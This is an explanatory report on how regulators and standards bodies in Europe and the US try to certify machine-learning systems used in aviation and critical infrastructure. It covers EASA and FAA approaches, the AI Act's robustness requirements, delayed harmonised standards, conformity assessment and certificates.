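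A separate test set gives a far better guarantee for large networks. If the engineers finalize the network before they test it, M is 1. With 10,000 new images, the formula gives a gap of 1.2 percentage points, regardless of the number of weights. Even if they use those images to choose the best of 1,000 trained networks, the gap is only 2.2 points. The consortium considered a bound of this type, from Kawaguchi and colleagues, but dismissed it because the number of possible networks is infinite. That looks like a misreading, since the bound counts only the networks that the engineers compare on the test images.

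The failure of the theoretical bounds matters less than it first appears, because a test set can also provide a guarantee. But that guarantee comes only after training, and EASA also hoped for one that could guide the design. It also depends as much as the theoretical bounds do on the data coming from the right source. For the French speech recogniser, either kind of bound would have applied only to French airports.

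The consortium ended up relying on "a bundle of clues" about generalisation: tests on varied data, simulations, estimates of uncertainty and an analysis of each kind of mistake. This is sensible engineering, but it doesn't provide the quantified guarantee that the objective requires.

#### Robustness

EASA's robustness objectives were difficult to apply in practice. To check that training is stable, engineers have to retrain a network on altered data and compare the results. The consortium estimated that training the large speech model once would take about 2,000 days on its server's CPUs, because the GPU had too little memory. A smaller version took ten hours to train on the GPU but got almost every word wrong. An auditor repeating this check may therefore need access to the applicant's computers, or to equally expensive ones.

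Tests with disturbed inputs were more feasible. Motion blur, random noise and extra brightness all ruined the damage detector's performance, though its detection of one of the two classes of dent withstood slightly more disturbance. The speech models performed fairly well until recordings were about 25% shorter than normal, and then deteriorated. The consortium could not generate accents artificially in this way, so it had to look for more recordings.

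Numalis also applied Saimple to the speech model. The consortium believes nobody had used a formal method on such a model before. The tool proved that part of the transcript of one recording would stay the same under small amounts of noise, but it ran out of computing capacity before finding the noise level at which the words would change. The consortium admits that some of the results can't yet be interpreted properly.

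Another tool settled all ten ACAS Xu properties on which Katz and colleagues had tested Reluplex. Those properties concern single advisories, so this result is not enough to support the consortium's conclusion that formal methods can also show whether a sequence of advisories keeps two aircraft apart.

### Where the European rules stand

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA's summary for the September conference lists only the first.

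EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement, the issue adds Level 3 applications, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. EASA plans no further issue under its current roadmap.

Manufacturers also need an industry standard that shows in detail how to comply. The European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE have been working on one, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019, but it is still a draft. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA, gives a target of June 2026 and reports that the committee still had about 1,800 comments from its first ballot to address. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with a committee meeting on 7 December. The documents with worked examples and supporting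 information are due in mid-2027.

The first edition of the standard will apply only up to level C, and only to networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It does not cover information security or human factors. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B, and that EASA worried the standard would come too late to support its own rules.

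In the meantime, EASA applies its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's 2026 summary doesn't mention any.

### The American approach

The FAA has started with individual products instead of general guidance. An applicant proposes a use for machine learning, then agrees with the FAA on what evidence will be enough, and the agreement is recorded in a document called an issue paper. The FAA intends to generalise from these cases later. Like EASA, it wants to begin with low-risk functions and with networks that do not learn in service.

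The main example is a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces a calculation that needs much more computing power. Collins chose a level D function, in which a bad recommendation has little effect on safety and the pilot makes the final decision. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA accepted this method of showing compliance and documented it in an approved issue paper. This account comes from Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins.

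The two agencies also disagree about what to examine. The FAA is concerned that the draft standard concentrates on the development process and not enough on the finished network. It expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and to show that the deployed system meets them:

- how closely its outputs match the correct ones in the data
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating domain
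- its expected error on new inputs
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much its output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs

This seems the better emphasis, because passengers depend on the deployed network, not on the records of its development. But the FAA will face the same obstacles as MLEAP. An estimate of expected error is only as reliable as the data behind it, and checking that the data cover each input's range works much better for altitude and speed than for pixels.

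Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for manufacturers, want the agencies to accept each other's findings and warn that separate approvals could make some uses of AI too expensive. Both agencies accept DO-178C today, and the joint standard could serve the same purpose for machine learning if both endorse it.

### What the process can and cannot support

The speech recogniser is a good argument for learning assurance. An engineer who had to write down the required accents and compare the list with the training data would have noticed that the recordings all came from French airports. That check takes almost no effort and doesn't depend on a theory of generalisation. Learning assurance can also catch overfitting, wrong labels and errors introduced when engineers convert a network for another chip.

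No step in the process measures a failure rate anywhere near one in a billion flight hours. No one knows how many dangerous faults remain in a network that meets all the objectives, because hardly any such networks have been in service. The committee's presentation is also ambiguous about what approval would mean. It describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but it also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and acceptance of some error. A network that is wrong on 2% of images fits only the second description.

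Regulators reply that they do not intend to rely on a network for one-in-a-billion reliability. Engineers still have to assess the hazards of each function, and they can't use the new standard for a component above level C. This is a strong reply, because level C corresponds to failures with "major" effects, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload, and FAA guidance allows about one of these per 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes 300,000 hours without a failure. A large fleet or a good simulator could log that many hours, so a regulator could reasonably ask for such a measurement.

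The rest of the system can also compensate for some of a model's errors. A speech recogniser that just meets its target would get every word of a ten-word instruction right only about 35% of the time, if its errors were independent. That may be tolerable while the pilot also hears the controller, but not if the transcript goes straight to the autopilot. But EASA writes that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, since people can trust a system too much or too little.

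An independent technical safeguard is easier to assess. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the requirements for a network aren't relaxed just because it is part of a larger system, so the designer has to show that the safeguard works. If a network fails once in 100,000 hours and its failure could be catastrophic, the safeguard may miss at most one failure in 10,000 to meet the target of one in a billion hours. Engineers could support that claim by showing that the safeguard catches 30,000 injected failures without missing any, as long as these include cases in which fog obscures the view of both the network's camera and the safeguard's.

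## European law and AI certificates

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs a third-party check under other EU law. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes safety components for managing road traffic and for supplying water, gas, heating and electricity.

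The Act therefore applies to some AI in power grids, but the company that develops such a system may assess it itself, without any outside check. The European standard that is meant to explain how to assess robustness is still at an early stage.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics were used. The article does not require the provider to declare a figure for robustness.

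High-risk systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. This wording is broad enough to cover a flipped bit in a weight, a broken sensor or a citywide power cut. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't require it.

Suppose a neural network controls the pressure in a city's water pipes. The backup might be a simple controller that takes over if the network stops responding. The fail-safe plan might be to leave the valves where they are and call an operator. If the network and the backup read the same faulty pressure sensor, the backup won't help. Article 15 doesn't explicitly require the backup to be independent.

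Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to the robustness requirement. It advises that if a provider can't adequately guarantee robustness, the system must be able to interrupt its own operation in a controlled way. This works for many machines, but it isn't safe for a grid controller when the grid has just lost a power line.

Article 15 requires systems that keep learning in service to limit feedback loops. For example, if an AI system sends inspectors only to the pipes it classifies as weak and then learns from the leaks they find, it gets no data about the weak pipes it classified as sound. The article also requires protection against attacks, such as tampering with the training data.

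The article contains no failure rate, no test method and no definition of "appropriate". The Act leaves these details largely to technical standards.

### From the article to a presumption of compliance

A standard goes through several steps before it has legal effect under the Act:

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write it.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, prepares a draft.
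3. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft in a stage called the enquiry.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the final version.
5. The Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it submits a standard that passes for citation in the EU's Official Journal.

Under Article 40, authorities presume that a system following the cited standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can rebut this presumption of conformity with evidence. A provider may use other methods but must then justify them itself. If no suitable standard arrives, the Commission can adopt common specifications with the same legal effect.

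If a standard let providers choose their own robustness thresholds, as ISO/IEC 24029 does, a system could gain the presumption of conformity by meeting a lenient one. The Commission's review is the main opportunity to prevent this.

### How missing standards delayed the law

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

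Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, gives two reasons for the delay that are particularly relevant to robustness. JTC 21 is unusually large and its members come from very different backgrounds, so agreement takes time. The Commission also asked for standards in areas with no state of the art. Working faster helps less with this second problem. For example, a committee can't easily standardise a test for whether a data set represents the real world when the MLEAP project found no satisfactory one.

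In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that small groups of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. They called the measure exceptional and temporary, and aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

The following month, the Commission proposed postponing the rules. The result, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It changed the dates as follows:

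| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, including those in critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Cooley describes the late standards as the main reason for postponing the Annex III rules. The regulation also cites missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The Commission had proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards and other support, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply even if the robustness standard is still missing.

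If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Substation equipment can last for decades, so a grid operator could still be using an exempt system in the 2040s. The exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid major improvements, because a significant redesign would trigger a full assessment.

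### The robustness standard is now Part 5

Sources disagree about which standard covers robustness because JTC 21 renumbered the parts of EN 18229, its series on trustworthy AI. In May 2025, DIN, Germany's standards institute, listed the subject of prEN 18229-2 ("pr" marks a draft) as accuracy and robustness in an online entry from its *AI trustworthiness framework* project. AESIA's guide still used this numbering in December 2025.

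*AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg standards body's Portail Qualité, listed Part 2 as transparency by July 2026. On 4 August, DIN opened separate projects for accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5. The confusion persists because DIN's current entry for Part 2 keeps the old title, although its abstract describes a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry also gives transparency as the subject.

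| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft available |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | German project opened in August 2026, no draft listed |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | German project opened in August 2026, no draft listed |

The committee may be less far behind than its late start suggests, since it could reuse text it wrote for the old Part 2. The first standard for high-risk systems to be published, EN 18286 on quality management, took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its publication in October 2026. At that pace, however, the enquiry on robustness would have to begin this month for the standard to appear by 2 December 2027, and the Commission would still have to review it.

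EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, including who is responsible for testing. It doesn't specify how robust the tested system has to be, so it can't fill the gap.

There is also a dispute about who writes these standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) describes a complainant who asked the Commission for documents about the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and argued that standard-setting has to respect transparency and participation rights. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. This matters because a harmonised standard largely determines what a vague legal phrase such as "appropriate level" means in practice. If some of the experts work for companies that will have to follow the standard, outsiders should at least be able to find out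 which ones.

### Who checks a system for critical infrastructure?

The provider of a high-risk AI system for critical infrastructure assesses for itself whether the system complies with the EU AI Act. The text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page requires this procedure, called internal control, for every use in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, and critical infrastructure is point 2. The procedure doesn't involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

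The provider has three things to check, according to Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*:

- Its quality management system complies with the Act.
- The technical documentation shows that the AI system meets the requirements, including Article 15.
- The design process and the plan for monitoring the system in use match that documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system. The mark on an AI safety component for a grid is therefore based on the provider's own judgement. The Act requires the provider to document its tests, and authorities can demand the documents later, but nobody outside the company has to examine them before the system goes into use.

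Providers of biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd, can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise, they need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Because the standards are late, a company selling face recognition may need one, while a company selling a grid safety component doesn't, even without standards.

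The Act's recitals justify this difference partly by professional certifiers' limited experience with AI outside product safety. That was a reasonable concern when the law was written. A grid operator can also examine a system more expertly than most customers, but the people who lose power in a blackout didn't choose the supplier. The Commission can extend third-party assessment to critical infrastructure after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The new regulation has no authorisation code for notified bodies covering critical infrastructure, so for now an operator that wants an outside opinion has to arrange it on a voluntary basis.

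For other critical systems, the answer depends on which law covers the product:

| System | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Safety component in an electricity or water network | The provider |
| AI in a lift or medical device | Usually a notified body, under the law for that product |
| AI in industrial machinery | Whoever the EU's machinery law requires, with AI requirements due by August 2028 |
| AI in an aircraft | Aviation authorities, whose rules have to take the Act's requirements into account |
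| AI in a road vehicle | Vehicle approval authorities, on a similar basis |

Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. For a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer must also follow harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements. Robustness is one of these requirements, so the manufacturer can't use this option until a standard or specification covers it.

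It can also be unclear whether a system counts as a safety component. The amended definition covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and components whose failure would endanger people or property. AI used only to optimise performance is normally excluded. Software that reroutes power to save money would still be high-risk if its failure could endanger people, for instance by cutting off a hospital. The provider makes the initial classification and has an incentive to classify its product as an optimiser.

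### Three kinds of certificate

A grid operator that isn't satisfied with self-assessment can ask suppliers for an independent certificate. Suppose it wants software that detects overheating transformers in thermal images. A supplier might offer a certificate for its management system, its development process or the product:

| What the certificate covers | What the assessor examines | What could still be wrong |
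|---|---|---|
| Management system | Whether the company has policies, responsibilities and risk assessments for AI, and follows them | The company may have accepted a detector that misses too many hot transformers |
| Development process | How the company specifies, trains, tests and maintains its models | A well-documented process may have produced a poor detector |
| Tested product | How one version performs in specified tests | The tests may not resemble the operator's substations, or the supplier may have changed the software |

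ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main standard for AI management systems. It requires a company to set an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct problems. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy for any product. Each certificate has a stated scope, so a large company can certify one department and leave out the one that makes a given product.

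ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the organisations that carry out these audits, including the competence of their auditors. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for management-system auditors. Under that general standard, a certified company must not imply that its product is certified. This rule is necessary because a buyer could easily mistake "certified to ISO/IEC 42001" for a statement about the software.

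An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 for the Act's quality-management requirements, which are about making compliant products.

A product test gives more direct evidence. If the detector finds the overheating transformer in all of a laboratory's 3,000 test images, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that its miss rate for such images is below 0.1%. But if all the images were taken on summer days in Spain, the result is poor evidence of how the detector will perform on winter nights in Finland. The test report therefore has to describe the images, and the operator has to compare them with its own.

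The three certificates are most useful together. The product test measures how the current version performs, and the process certificate gives some reason to expect that the supplier will test the next version properly. The management certificate shows that someone in the company is responsible if a version is bad.

### What LNE certifies

LNE, the French national testing laboratory that took part in MLEAP, has offered a certificate for AI development processes since 2021. Its auditors examine how a company designs, develops and evaluates AI, and how it keeps systems working properly after release.

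For the transformer detector, they could ask how the supplier turned the customer's needs into requirements, where the images came from, and whether the team kept the test images separate from the training images. They could also ask what happens when a customer reports a missed fault. They could learn, for example, that nobody had collected any winter images.

For the process certificate, the company evaluates its own models and LNE checks its method of doing so. The certificate doesn't establish how many hot transformers a particular detector finds. LNE tests AI systems as a separate service. The certificate also doesn't cover the customer's side, such as whether a control-room operator notices the alarm in time.

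Process certification resembles how aviation authorities treat conventional software, except that those authorities approve a particular aircraft with a particular software version. A process certificate can cover products that the company hasn't built yet, so the buyer should also ask for the test results of the version on offer.

### Two standards in preparation

In July 2026, Portail Qualité listed two international projects as still under development. The first, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a series on functional safety and AI that is meant to connect AI to the methods of IEC 61508.

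An earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 from 2024, gives an idea of the approach. It classifies AI by how a system uses it. A network that can trigger an emergency shutdown by itself needs more scrutiny than one that engineers use only during design. The report also distinguishes AI that existing safety standards can handle, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. A small network whose properties engineers can prove, like those in ACAS Xu, would be easier to place in one of the first two categories than a large language model would be.

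TS 22440 would add requirements, guidance and worked examples to this framework. An assessor could then ask for specific evidence before accepting a network in a shutdown system. This would improve on IEC 61508, which offers little help with a component that has no line-by-line specification. Applying TS 22440 probably won't produce a measured failure rate, because IEC 61508 itself handles systematic faults through prescribed practices.

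The second project, ISO/IEC 42007, is for organisations that design certification schemes. A scheme sets out what an assessor examines and by which methods, what result counts as a pass and when the certificate expires. Two organisations can both promise "trustworthy AI" even if one's scheme involves reading documents and the other's involves testing the software. A common framework would make such differences easier to see. According to its title, though, the standard offers only high-level guidance, so each organisation would still have to choose the tests and the pass mark.

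Europe is also preparing its own conformity assessment framework, prEN 18285. If the two documents use different terms for the same kinds of assessment, they could add to the confusion they are supposed to reduce.

### Can a paid assessor be independent?

Companies usually choose and pay their own certifiers, so a strict certifier may lose business to a lenient one. The French breast-implant maker PIP is a well-known example of how little a certificate can reveal. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system, but PIP was filling implants with industrial silicone. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the certifier visited eight times in ten years and always announced its visits. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. The court held that the medical-device rules of the time did not generally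 require certifiers to do either unless there was evidence of a problem.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat also provides evidence that payment affects what auditors report. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

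The usual safeguard is accreditation, in which a national body checks that certifiers are competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also bars certifiers from advising companies on the management systems they certify. This removes one conflict of interest, but the company still chooses its certifier. The AI Act has the same weakness, since providers of biometric systems can normally choose any notified body. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that randomly assigning certifiers and rechecking their work would help more, although the researchers changed several things at once and pollution is easier to measure than robustness.

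### Who decides what is good enough?

Another objection is that a provider can set an easy threshold and then pass its own test. Article 15 only partly prevents this. The provider has to declare the system's accuracy, so a buyer can reject a detector that finds 90% of overheating transformers in favour of one that finds 99%. But the comparison works only if both suppliers use the same metric on similar images. Under the article, the Commission must encourage common benchmarks and measurement methods, which would make these comparisons easier.

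Common benchmarks would be less informative if suppliers trained their models to do well on them. An operator can avoid this problem by testing every candidate model on a private set of images from its own substations. This is inexpensive compared with a blackout, and it doesn't depend on the supplier's choice of threshold. A small water company may have too few images of rare faults to do this, so it would benefit most if several utilities shared a test set.

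### Certificates for software that changes

Certifiers of management systems usually make a surveillance visit once a year and repeat the full audit every three years. An AI supplier that updates its model every month could release twelve versions between two visits. The management system certificate would remain valid because it does not cover a particular version of the model, but a product certificate can become outdated with the first update.

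Under Article 43, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. If a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. This exemption is a sensible compromise for small, predictable updates, such as adjusting an alarm level within a tested range. It is much less convincing if the plan merely states that the model will be retrained on new data, because nobody can predict which inputs the new model will get wrong.

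For critical infrastructure, the provider first decides whether a change is substantial and then carries out any new assessment itself. An operator can protect itself by contract, for example by requiring the supplier to announce every update, repeat a fixed set of tests and let the operator return to the previous version.

### Liability after an accident

Providers also face penalties if their assessments are wrong. Under the AI Act, fines for breaking the requirements on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable under the directive even if it wasn't careless and the product was certified. The injured person has to show that the product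 was defective and caused the damage.

This liability gives companies a good reason to test beyond what a certifier requires, but it works best for failures frequent enough to affect their finances. If a grid controller has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, its supplier will probably sell it for many years without paying anything. A small supplier might also go bankrupt before it could compensate everyone. The directive covers individuals' injuries, property damage and some other losses, but not a factory's lost production during a blackout, so the operator has to settle in its contract who pays for that.
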